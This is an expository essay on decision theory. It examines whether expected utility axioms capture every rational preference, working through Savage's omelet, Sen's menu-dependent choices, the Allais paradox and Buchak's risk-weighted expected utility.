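# Can Bayesian decision theory represent every rational preference?

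## What Bayesian decision theory says, and what it would mean to capture a preference

Bayesian decision theory is the standard account of how a rational person chooses when she does not know what her choice will lead to. She has a degree of belief in each way the world might be, and these degrees obey the laws of probability. She also assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. She prefers the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Frank Ramsey sketched such a theory in 1926. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern worked it out for cases where the probabilities are known. Leonard Savage (1972) went further in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, and derived the probabilities themselves from the person's preferences.

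Lara Buchak, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), counts four challenges to the claim that Bayesian decision theory covers every rational preference: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't be measured against each other, beliefs too imprecise for a single probability, and aversion to risk. Critics have supported such challenges with examples of people whose preferences seem sensible but fit no pair of probability and utility functions. How much such an example proves depends on what "fit" means, and defining it requires some formal concepts.

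### An egg that may be rotten

Savage explained his terms with an omelet. Someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you have to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The numbers in brackets are utilities invented for illustration.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
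| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet (100) | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (95) | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (75) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed (78) | five-egg omelet (80) |

The columns are states, ways the world might be that you do not control. The cells are outcomes, which can include anything you care about, such as money, health, the welfare of other people, or a saucer to wash. An act is a row, which assigns an outcome to each state. Savage also counts a whole plan as one act, so "break it into the bowl, and if that goes wrong have toast" is a single choice made at the start.

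Suppose the carton came with a reliable guarantee that one egg in ten is rotten. Breaking the egg into the bowl then amounts to a lottery, which is a set of outcomes with given probabilities. This lottery has a 0.9 chance of a six-egg omelet and a 0.1 chance of no omelet. A "prospect" is either an act or a lottery.

For a lottery L with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the expected utility is

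EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The formula for an act is the same, except that the person's own probability for each state replaces the given one. If you think the egg is good with probability 0.9, the bowl has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. The saucer has 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 75 = 93, and throwing the egg away has 78.2. The saucer has the highest expected utility, so according to the theory you should use it. If your probability that the egg is good rises above 0.9375, the bowl becomes the better choice.

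### The four axioms

It is not obvious where numbers like 95 and 75 could come from. The usual answer is to start from preferences and work back to the numbers. Write A ≽ B when the person finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B when she strictly prefers A, and A ∼ B when she is indifferent. Write pA + (1 − p)B for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be lotteries. The four axioms now go by von Neumann and Morgenstern's names:

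- Completeness: for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. She can rank any two lotteries, if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is a probability p such that B ∼ pA + (1 − p)C. Some gamble between the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: for any A, B and C, and any p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, never changes which side she prefers.

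Another assumption, implicit in the notation, is that a lottery whose prizes are lotteries counts as the same as the simple lottery with the same final chances. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this assumption separately, as Reduction.

Completeness and transitivity put the lotteries in an order. Mongin (1997) explains in *Expected Utility Theory* that continuity then allows numbers to represent that order, and independence gives the numbers the form of an expectation. Most of the dispute has been over independence, yet it is not explicit in the axiomatic derivation of utility that von Neumann and Morgenstern added as an appendix to the second edition of their book. Mongin credits the modern derivation to Marschak and to Herstein and Milnor in the early 1950s.

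Writers also disagree about what a preference is. Savage distrusted introspection and wanted a person's decisions to settle what she prefers, at least in principle. To tell indifference from preference, he suggested adding a tiny bonus to one of two acts. If the person is indifferent, she will then choose whichever act has the bonus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how the definition of preference affects completeness, the requirement that a person prefer one option or be indifferent for every pair. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, completeness follows automatically, because a person facing two options has to end up with something. But most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, which leaves open whether rationality requires completeness.

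### From preferences to numbers

The same entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses three holidays to show how preferences can yield utilities. In the example, you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Where Bangkok lies between the other two depends on which lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam you find exactly as good as a trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4.

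The general proof extends this trick. With finitely many outcomes there is a best and a worst, and we can assume that the person is not indifferent between them. By continuity, each outcome x is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst. Let u(x) be the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, she can swap every outcome in a lottery for its matching gamble without making the lottery better or worse. After these swaps, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and her chance of the best is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), which is the lottery's expected utility. Independence also implies that a higher chance of the best outcome is better. So she ranks lotteries by their expected utility, even if she never calculates it.

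Preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a real-valued function u on outcomes such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). A result of this kind is called a representation theorem.

The function is "unique up to positive affine transformation". If u represents the preferences, so does any u′ = a·u + b with a greater than 0, and nothing else does. Celsius converts to Fahrenheit in the same way, by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. If we had put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. The ratios between differences are the same on every such scale. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so it means nothing to call one holiday twice as good as another, or to claim on this basis that Cardiff is worth more to you than to me.

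Numbers that record only the order of the outcomes would not be enough. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 has an average of 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. Renumbering the top outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now has the higher average.

### Why one broken axiom is enough

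Critics of the theory rely on the other direction of the theorem, and it is much the easier one to prove. Suppose some u does represent a person's preferences. Then all four axioms follow:

- Expected utilities are real numbers, and of any two real numbers one is at least as large as the other. Her preferences are complete.
- "At least as large as" is transitive among numbers, so her preferences are transitive.
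- If EU(A) ≥ EU(B) ≥ EU(C), and A and C differ in value, set p = (EU(B) − EU(C)) / (EU(A) − EU(C)). The lottery pA + (1 − p)C then has exactly the expected utility of B, as continuity requires. (If A and C have the same value, any p will do.)
- The expected utility of pA + (1 − p)C is p·EU(A) + (1 − p)·EU(C). Subtract the corresponding sum for pB + (1 − p)C. The terms in C cancel, and p·(EU(A) − EU(B)) is left, which has the same sign as EU(A) − EU(B). That is independence.

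So if her preferences violate any axiom even once, no utility function represents them. This holds whatever values u takes, because the argument doesn't rely on any particular ones. But it does assume a fixed list of outcomes, so a person who is free to change the list can avoid the conclusion.

### Savage's version

People often have to make decisions without being given the probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit may have weather statistics, but she still has to judge how far they apply to today. Savage therefore started from preferences over acts, with no probabilities given, and set out postulates from which a probability function and a utility function can be derived.

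His first postulate combines completeness and transitivity. The second, the sure-thing principle, serves the same purpose as independence. Let E be any event (a set of states), and let X, Y, Z and W be outcomes.

| Act | If E | If not E |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

If you prefer f to g, you must prefer f′ to g′. The two acts in each pair have the same outcome when E does not happen, so only their outcomes under E can affect the comparison. As with independence, f and g share the term for not-E, and it cancels.

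The next two postulates let us infer a person's beliefs from their preferences. They require that how good an outcome is not depend on the state in which it occurs, and that which of two events a person would rather bet on not depend on the size of the prize. Given these, someone who would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails must think heads more likely. With two further postulates, Savage proved that the person prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. Only one probability function fits her preferences, while we can still choose the zero point and the unit of her utility function as we like.

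The last two postulates differ in kind from the rest. One of them is that the person is not indifferent between everything. The other is in effect that there are events of arbitrarily small probability, such as long runs of coin tosses. Neither is very plausible as a rule of rationality, and breaking them need not put a person beyond the reach of expected utility. Somebody who is indifferent between all acts fits a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. A person who breaks completeness, transitivity or the sure-thing principle has no such way out as long as her outcomes stay as they are. (Richard Jeffrey later built a version of the theory that does without the sure-thing principle.)

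### Three senses of "capture"

Anna is ordering drinks for a weekend that may be hot or cold. She would rather have an order that brings lemonade if it is hot and cocoa if it is cold than one that always brings lemonade or one that always brings cocoa. Her preference is reasonable. But if the only outcomes are "lemonade" and "cocoa", the expected utility of her favourite order is P(hot)·u(lemonade) + P(cold)·u(cocoa). This is a weighted average of the two drinks' utilities, so it cannot be higher than both. With these outcomes, therefore, no probability and utility functions represent her preferences.

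The problem arises because Anna wants lemonade in hot weather and cocoa in cold weather, but the outcomes were described without the weather. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which treats it as a recognized requirement of Savage's theory that outcomes specify everything that matters to the person. If we assign a utility of 1 to "lemonade in hot weather" and "cocoa in cold weather", and 0 to the two mismatched outcomes, the problem disappears.

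A pair of probability and utility functions can also fit a person's preferences perfectly while misrepresenting her beliefs. Suppose Anna thinks a hot weekend exactly as likely as a cold one. A probability of 1/2 for each, with the utilities just given, ranks the orders correctly. But so does a probability of 1/4 for hot weather, if we raise the utility of lemonade in hot weather to 2 and lower that of cocoa in cold weather to 2/3. Every order then has the same expected utility as before, even though the probabilities are no longer Anna's. Savage's theorem rules out such pairs only because it also uses preferences over acts such as one that yields "lemonade in hot weather" on a cold weekend, which the encyclopedia entry reasonably calls nonsensical.

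So to say that the theory captures a preference can mean any of the following:

- (a) Some probability and utility functions fit the preference, with the outcomes described as given.
- (b) Some functions fit it once the outcomes are described more finely.
- (c) The functions that fit also match what the person really believes and her real reasons for preferring what she does.

A proof that someone breaks an axiom refutes only (a). Defenders of the theory usually reply by describing the outcomes more finely, as we just did for Anna. A critic can accept the finer description and still deny that the resulting functions have much to do with how the person thinks. Thoma notes in *Decision Theory* that the theorems show that someone who obeys the axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but don't rule out representing her in some other way too. A utility function also doesn't include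 the reasons for a preference. Anna's numbers would be the same whether she liked lemonade on hot days because she was thirsty or because a friend who loves it visits only when the sun is out.

### Is there anything for the numbers to match?

Whether (c) is even a sensible thing to ask for depends on what one takes utility to be. On what Thoma calls the constructivist interpretation, which she finds in Savage, utilities and probabilities are a convenient way of summarizing preferences and nothing more. Realists hold that utility is a real quantity in the person's mind, these days usually the strength of her desires, and that probability is her actual degree of belief. (Terminology varies. Buchak's own use of "constructivism" leaves room for someone to think that preferences define utility and that utility is psychologically real all the same.)

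Constructivists and realists disagree about an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. A woman prefers £100 for certain to a lottery with a 20% chance of £1,000 and an 80% chance of nothing, although the lottery's average payout is £200. Utilities of 0, 1 and 4 for £0, £100 and £1,000 fit this preference, since they give the lottery an expected utility of 0.8, less than the utility of £100. Economists standardly interpret such utilities as declining marginal utility, meaning that each extra pound is worth less to her than the one before. But she may value every pound equally and dislike risk. Constructivists hold that there is no fact beyond her preferences for the utilities to misrepresent. Realists would reply that the utilities misrepresent her attitude to risk as an attitude to money.

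I find it hard to see how the theorem alone could settle this, and

 most of the economists who argued over it in the 1950s concluded that it could not. Mongin reconstructs the dispute. Take three outcomes, c, c′ and c″, in falling order of preference, and suppose that a person prefers an even chance of c or c″ to having c′ for certain. Then ½U(c) + ½U(c″) > U(c′), from which it follows that U(c) − U(c′) > U(c′) − U(c″). This holds on every scale that represents her preferences, and it is tempting to conclude that she prefers c to c′ more strongly than she prefers c′ to c″. But the four axioms contain nothing about strength of preference. Adding an axiom that does concern it yields a second function W on outcomes, and without yet another axiom there is no reason to expect W to be a rescaling of U. John Harsanyi was the prominent dissenter. He needed U to measure true differences in preference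 for his argument linking expected utility to utilitarianism.

The choice of interpretation also changes what the advice to maximize expected utility means. A realist can tell someone that, given her beliefs and desires, she has picked the wrong act. As Thoma points out, a constructivist cannot say this. A person who obeys the axioms already maximizes expected utility just by acting on her preferences, and a person who breaks them has no utility function to maximize. The constructivist must instead advise people to have preferences that obey the axioms.

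### Consistent aims and reasonable aims

"Rational" is ambiguous too. It can mean that a person's preferences are consistent with each other and serve whatever aims she has, or it can mean that her aims are reasonable. Someone who would give up her health and friends to own the world's largest collection of bottle tops can satisfy every axiom above, but we might still call her irrational in the second sense.

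Bayesian decision theory is about rationality in the sense of consistency. Savage offered his postulates as a "logic-like criterion of consistency", and he did not expect them to bring two reasonable people with the same evidence to agree. Thoma observes that anyone who thinks some ends are irrational in themselves will find the theory incomplete at best, but this is no objection to it, because it was never meant to judge ends. A successful counterexample must therefore be a person who breaks an axiom without being inconsistent, whether or not we admire what she wants. Defenders of the theory who argue that a series of trades can lead such a person to a sure loss are likewise trying to show that she fails by her own standards.

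Once outcomes can be redescribed, it is harder to avoid the question of which aims are reasonable. If any difference can count as a difference between outcomes, any preference can be made to look consistent, and the axioms exclude nothing. Some philosophers have responded by limiting which differences it is rational to care about, which is itself a judgment about aims.

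## The polite guest: choices that depend on what else is on offer

A person can break the theory's rules without facing any uncertainty. The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, imagines a guest who picks his slice of cake before somebody else does. He takes the medium slice when the plate holds a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when there is no large one. He would happily eat more cake, but he thinks it rude to take the biggest slice.

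### Why no ranking of the slices fits him

The guest's choices violate a condition that Sen calls property alpha, also known as the contraction condition or Chernoff's condition. A menu is the set of available options, and C(A) is the set of options a person is willing to choose from menu A. Property alpha says that if B is a part of A, and x belongs to both B and C(A), then x belongs to C(B). Removing options you didn't choose should not make you unwilling to choose the one you did, just as the tallest person in England, if she lives in Leeds, is also the tallest person in Leeds.

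No fixed ranking of the slices can explain the guest's choices as always taking a slice that ranks at least as high as everything else on the plate. He takes the medium slice from three, so medium would have to rank at least as high as small. He should then be willing to take medium when only small and medium are there, but he isn't. Fixed utilities can't explain his choices either. Without uncertainty, the expected utility of a slice is just its utility, so the choice from three slices requires u(medium) ≥ u(small), while the choice from two requires u(small) > u(medium).

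This argument rules out any fixed relation between pairs of slices, even a cyclic one, without assuming the ranking is transitive. That is why Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, treat the guest's choices as a threat to something more basic than transitivity.

If we only offered him two slices at a time, we would never notice a problem. He takes the smaller slice from any pair, and these choices fit a complete and transitive ranking with the small slice on top. But this ranking wrongly predicts that he will also take the small slice when offered all three. When we write A ≽ B, we leave out the menu, and so assume that the comparison doesn't depend on what else is available. When it does, economists call this menu dependence.

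### Renaming the slices

The obvious reply is that "the medium slice" is too coarse a description. Taking it is polite if a larger slice stays on the plate but rude if it is the largest one, so these are different outcomes for someone who cares about manners. The following utilities, invented for illustration, reproduce the guest's choices.

| Slice taken | A larger slice stays on the plate | No larger slice is there |
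|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 2 | 0 |
| Large | 3 | 0 |

When all three slices are on offer, he can get a utility of 1, 2 or 0, so he takes the medium. When only the two smaller ones are on offer, he can get 1 or 0, so he takes the small. The 3 matters only if an even larger slice is added. Expected utility theory can therefore represent the guest in sense (b) if we describe the outcomes in more detail. It arguably represents him in sense (c) too, since the distinction we added is the one he cares about.

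But property alpha survives only because it no longer applies to this pair of choices. The two-slice menu now contains "medium, as the largest slice there", which is not on the three-slice menu, so the smaller menu is no longer part of the larger one. Baccelli and Mongin say that alpha holds "vacuously" here, and they want more from a successful defence. They argue that if alpha is a principle of rationality and the guest is rational, then alpha, together with his choice from three slices, should imply his choice from two, rather than merely allow it.

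Alpha still applies to some of his other choices. Suppose we remove the small slice instead of the large one. The two remaining options, "medium, with a larger slice there" and "large, as the largest", were both on the original menu, so a guest who took the medium slice from three must also take it from these two, as ours does. A guest who switched to the large slice would violate alpha even with the new names.

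Alpha rules out less as we put more detail into the options' names. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, consider writing the whole menu into every option, so that the guest chooses "medium from {small, medium, large}". Different menus then share no options, so no pattern of choices can violate alpha. The three authors propose instead to treat slices of the same size from different menus as the same option unless the menus differ in a feature that matters to the chooser. For the guest, that feature is whether a larger slice is available.

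Another possibility is to name the slices by rank, as "largest", "second-largest" and so on. Baccelli and Mongin count this among the renamings under which alpha doesn't apply, but that seems to be a mistake. The menu {second-largest, largest} is a part of {smallest, second-largest, largest}, so alpha does apply, and the guest satisfies it by taking the second-largest slice both times. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, had already argued that alpha applies to the guest's choices, and that they satisfy it, when they are described in his own terms. But names of this kind leave out size, so they fit a guest who cares only about rank and would be as pleased with the second-largest of three slivers as with the second-largest of three thick slices.

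### A norm that takes options off the menu

We can also leave the slices as they are and treat the guest's manners as a separate norm. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) represent a norm as a list of prohibitions, each naming a menu and an option that one must not choose from it. The only restriction is that every menu must have at least one permitted option. A person's choices are rational relative to the norm if there is a ranking such that she always chooses the permitted options that rank at least as high as every other permitted option.

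Suppose the norm forbids taking the largest of two or more slices. When offered a small, a medium and a large slice, the guest may take the small or the medium, and he takes the medium. When offered only the small and the medium, he may take only the small. Both choices fit the simplest ranking, on which more cake is better. This seems a natural way to describe him, since he likes the medium slice just as much when the large one isn't on offer, but thinks he shouldn't take it.

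Bossert and Suzumura also prove exactly which patterns of choice fit their model. Say that a person reveals x to be at least as good as y if she chooses x from a menu on which y was also permitted. Given the norm, her choices fit a complete and transitive ranking if and only if x is among her choices whenever it is permitted and a chain of these comparisons ranks it at least as high as each permitted option on the menu. When nothing is prohibited, this is a condition that economists already used for ordinary choice. Someone who follows a norm can still choose inconsistently, and her choices then violate the condition.

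Baccelli and Mongin credit the model with turning an anecdote about cake into proper choice theory, but they find that alpha again holds only vacuously. Adapted to the model, alpha says that if the permitted options on one menu are all permitted on another, and a person chooses y from the second, then they must choose y from the first, provided that y is permitted there. The medium slice isn't permitted on the two-slice menu, so alpha doesn't require the guest to choose it there. Baccelli and Mongin are right, though how much this matters depends on what we wanted from the model. Alpha doesn't explain why the guest takes the small slice, because the norm alone settles that choice. But if we only wanted to know whether a sensible ranking is compatible with his behaviour, the model provides one.

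A more practical objection is that the model's chooser never breaks a norm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a man who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years. He takes the last mango from the fruit tray, although he would never take the last pear. In the model, a norm against taking the last fruit would stop him from taking the mango, but without that norm the model can't explain why he leaves the pear. Redescription can easily account for both choices by giving rudeness a negative value. If a mango is worth 10 to him, a pear 3, nothing 0, and being rude −5, then taking the last mango is worth 5 and taking the last pear −2.

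Some menu dependence involves no prohibition. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take an example from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book on game theory, in which an arbitrator picks a settlement between two parties by considering how far each falls short of the best result it could have had. Suppose the settlements one party liked best become unavailable, so that the arbitrator's original choice is now the best one left for that party. It would no longer disappoint that party, but it would disappoint the other as much as before. So the arbitrator switches to a settlement that disappoints both a little. He violates alpha just as the guest does, yet it would be strange to say that any norm forbade the original settlement.

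### Tea, and then cocaine

In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites a woman to tea. She can go or stay at home, and she decides to go. The acquaintance then offers her cocaine as well, and she decides to stay at home instead.

She chooses tea over staying at home, then reverses her choice when the menu gains an option she doesn't want. The pattern is the same as in the cake example, but she reverses her choice because she has learned something about her host from the offer. In a milder case from Luce and Raiffa, a customer at an unfamiliar restaurant orders fish rather than steak, then switches to steak when he learns that frog's legs and fried snails are also available. In his experience, only good restaurants serve such things, and he trusts a good restaurant to cook a steak well.

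Bayesian theory handles evidence with a standard rule: on learning something, replace your probability for each state with its probability given what you have learned. Suppose that tea at an ordinary home is worth 10 to the woman, tea at a drug user's home −50, and staying away 0. (Cocaine is worth less than 0 to her.) Before the offer she thinks there is a 0.05 chance that her acquaintance uses drugs. The expected utility of going to tea is then

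0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 9.5 − 2.5 = 7,

which is better than 0, so she accepts. If the offer of cocaine settles the question, the probability rises to 1 and tea is worth −50. She stays at home. Her utilities are the same throughout, and only her probability has changed.

The offer can change her choice without proving that the host uses drugs. Going and staying are equally good when the probability that the host uses drugs is 1/6, since 5/6 × 10 − 1/6 × 50 = 0. For that probability to rise from 0.05 to 1/6, the odds have to rise from 1:19 to 1:5, a factor of 3.8. So she should stay at home if a drug user is more than 3.8 times as likely as anyone else to make such an offer.

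Much the same explanation works without probabilities. Bossert (2001), in *Choices, consequences, and rationality*, represents each option by the set of consequences it might have. Before the offer, going to tea might mean tea at an ordinary home or at a drug user's home. After the offer, only the drug user's home is possible. If the woman ranks the uncertain visit above staying at home, and staying at home above tea with a drug user, both of her choices fit a single ranking of these sets.

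Baccelli and Mongin complain that alpha is vacuous here too, because the uncertain visit is not on the second menu. The complaint seems weaker than it was for the cake, because we don't need to invent a new outcome to separate the two invitations. The theory already treats a 5% risk of bad company and a certainty of it as different prospects, whether or not alpha would otherwise be violated.

It's hard to see what the polite guest could learn from the third slice. He knows the size of every slice and what he will get whichever one he takes, so there is no uncertain state whose probability the third slice could change. Bhattacharyya and colleagues express the difference between him and the woman in terms of what each cares about. The woman wants to avoid the company of drug users, and she can state this aim without mentioning a menu. The menu only gives her information about whether tea would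 serve it. The guest wants to avoid taking the largest slice on offer, and this aim makes no sense without a menu.

The two examples differ in what happens when the extra option is taken away again, as Baccelli's discussion of the tea example shows. If the host withdraws the cocaine, the woman still stays at home, because the host is still a drug user whose company she doesn't want. Once she has this information, she makes the same choice from both menus and no longer violates alpha. But the guest goes back to the small slice whenever we take away the large one, however many times we bring it out and remove it.

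### What the person is trying to do

Sen's main concern was broader than alpha. He concluded that the idea of choices being consistent by themselves is "essentially confused", because we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something beyond the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Choosing the medium piece of cake from three and the small piece from two is inconsistent for a man who wants as much cake as he can get, but right for a man who wants as much as he can politely take.

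Redescription restores a consistent ranking, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that this doesn't refute Sen, because we could not have redescribed the slices without knowing that the guest minded taking the largest. Baccelli doubts that any of Sen's examples shows a rational person violating alpha once we describe the options as she sees them, so alpha may hold for all rational choice. But he thinks the examples strengthen Sen's case that we need to know what people care about. If the guest had a twin who made the same choices and had the same beliefs but didn't care about manners, only the twin would be inconsistent, and we couldn't tell which was which from their choices.

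This is awkward for anyone who hopes, as Savage did, to let a person's decisions settle what she prefers. To read the guest's preferences off his choices, we first need to list the outcomes he is choosing between, and that list depends on what matters to him. If we watched him at a dozen more teas, we could probably guess his rule, but our list of outcomes would then depend on that guess about his aims.

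## The Allais gambles: giving extra weight to certainty

In 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that became the most famous counterexample to expected utility theory. In one of them you choose between A and B:

- A: 1 million dollars for certain.
- B: a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

In the other you choose between C and D:

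- C: an 11% chance of 1 million and an 89% chance of nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of 5 million and a 90% chance of nothing.

(Allais's own amounts were in francs.) Many people choose A and D. A would make them rich for certain, and they don't want to risk that for a chance of more. With either C or D, they will probably get nothing, so they may as well try for the larger prize.

We can run all four gambles by drawing one ball from an urn of 100 numbered balls. The prizes in the table are in millions.

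| Gamble | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0 |

### Two inequalities that conflict

Suppose some utility function u represents a person who chooses A and D. Then both of these hold:

- A ≻ B, so u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0), and therefore 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).
- D ≻ C, so 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), and therefore 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

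These contradict each other. We assumed nothing about u, so the contradiction remains even if each extra million is worth less to her than the one before.

Choosing A and D violates the independence axiom. Let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of 5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. A is an 11% chance of a million mixed with an 89% chance of a million, while B is an 11% chance of L mixed with an 89% chance of a million. C and D are A and B with the 89% chance of a million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing. By independence, she should prefer A to B if and only if she prefers a million to L, and she should prefer C to D under the same condition. So she may choose A and C, or B and D, but not A and D.

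In the table, A and B have the same outcome on balls 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If you cover that column, A looks just like C and B looks just like D. Choosing A and D therefore violates Savage's sure-thing principle as well.

The argument from independence also relies on Reduction, to turn an 11% chance of playing L into a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Someone could reject Reduction instead of independence. Mongin, in *The Allais paradox*, notes that the experiments on these gambles don't show which assumption people violate. Most theorists blame independence, and he suspects they do so mainly because alternatives to expected utility are easier to develop if we keep Reduction.

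### What Allais was trying to show

Allais gave two reasons for choosing A and D. First, a very prudent person may care a great deal about certainty when she can have it, and only A offers it. Second, the chances within a gamble can complement each other, so we can't judge them one at a time. An 11% chance of a million completes a certainty in A, where the other 89% also brings a million, but not in C, where the other 89% brings nothing.

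The argument about complementary chances applies more widely, as an example from the engineer Morlat, another French participant in the debate, shows. Suppose you must choose between a 1% risk of the guillotine with a 50% chance of 2,000 francs, and a 2% risk with a 50% chance of a million francs. Otherwise, you get 1,000 francs. Many people would take the 1% risk. But if the risks were 49% and 50%, with the same chances of the same prizes, they would seem much alike, and many people would go for the million. Expected utility theory forbids this switch, because in both cases choosing the million means exchanging a 1% chance of 1,000 francs for a 1% chance of death, with the same improvement in the prize. A taste for certainty can't explain the choices, because none of the options has a certain outcome.

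Economists now mostly treat the Allais gambles as evidence that expected utility theory describes people badly. Mongin argues that Allais meant them to challenge the theory as a standard of rational choice. Mongin's evidence comes from the proceedings of a conference on risk held in Paris in May 1952. Defenders of the theory, including the economists Jacob Marschak and Paul Samuelson, had already conceded there that it described real behaviour poorly. When Allais remarked that Savage's theory didn't apply to real people, Savage didn't object. Allais therefore had little reason to refute a description that his opponents weren't defending. He said the only question was whether a rational man should follow the theory, and the article in which he published the gambles has "rational man" in its title.

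Allais thought that rationality under risk required three things: an ordering of one's options, the use of objective probabilities where they exist, and a preference for gambles that give a better chance of winning at least a given amount, whatever that amount is. Expected utility theory doesn't follow from these requirements. Allais proposed to find out whether rationality requires anything more by observing the choices of people whom everyone considers rational. He called this the "experimental definition" of rationality.

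Allais's argument could be taken to show that a rational person is allowed to choose A and D, or that a rational and very prudent person has to. Mongin thinks Allais leans toward the stronger conclusion, but the weaker one is enough to show that expected utility theory leaves out some rational preferences.

### Savage corrects himself

Savage himself first chose A and D, in a version with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million. He then wrote the gambles out as prizes on 100 numbered tickets and crossed out the 89 tickets that gave the same prize under both gambles in a pair. Each pair was now a choice between $500,000 and a 10/11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the $500,000, so he kept A, switched from D to C, and stood by the change.

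Mongin compares this to reflective equilibrium, the method in moral philosophy of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they agree. The method could also have led Savage to keep D and give up the sure-thing principle. Savage read the table one column at a time, but someone who cares about certainty has to read across each row, because no single column shows that A pays out on every ticket.

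In 1972, Ole Hagen pointed out that other tables fit the same probabilities. In our urn, D could pay its 5 million on balls 91 to 100 instead of balls 1 to 10. D would still offer a 10% chance of 5 million, but crossing out the shared outcomes would no longer reduce the two choices to the same one. Mongin therefore calls Savage's reasoning specious, which seems too harsh. If you care only about your chance of each prize, you won't mind which balls win, so you can always rearrange them as Savage did. Hagen's objection does apply to people who care about the arrangement, who may include those who want to avoid regret.

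### Counting up from the worst outcome

Another response is to accept the choices and change the theory. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory starts from a different way of calculating ordinary expected utility. You order a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and begin with the utility of the worst, since you are sure to do at least that well. For each step up to the next outcome, you add the gain in utility multiplied by your chance of getting that outcome or a better one.

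Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, changes only the multiplier. Instead of the chance p itself she uses r(p), where r is the person's risk function. It runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as p rises. For outcomes x₁ to xₙ in rising order, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

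If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², a chance of improvement counts for less than its probability unless the improvement is certain. A coin flip for $100 or nothing is then worth only $25 to someone who values every dollar equally.

Suppose the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million are 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p². B's worst outcome is nothing, so we start at 0. The chance of getting at least 1 million is 0.99, so we add 0.99² × 1 = 0.9801. The chance of getting 5 million is 0.10, so we add 0.10² × 1 = 0.01. The total is 0.9901.

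| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.0200 |

An expected utility maximizer with these utilities chooses B and D. An agent with the same utilities who also applies the risk function prefers A to B and D to C, as in Allais's example.

Choosing A over B raises the chance of getting at least a million from 99% to 100%, and choosing C over D raises it from 10% to 11%. Squaring the probabilities gives the first increase a weight of 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199 and the second a weight of only 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021. This captures Allais's idea that the value of a chance depends on the chances around it. It also fits Morlat's example, since squaring gives more weight to raising your chance of survival from 98% to 99% than to raising it from 50% to 51%.

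With r(p) = p², any utility for 5 million between 1.21 and 2.99, not just 2, gives the Allais choices. More generally, these choices require r(0.11) − r(0.10) to be smaller than 1 − r(0.99), which is true for any r that gets steeper as p increases.

Economists had developed similar "rank-dependent" theories in the 1980s. John Quiggin's theory took the probabilities as given, whereas Buchak wanted a theory for people with their own degrees of belief, and her formula keeps those beliefs separate from their attitudes to risk.

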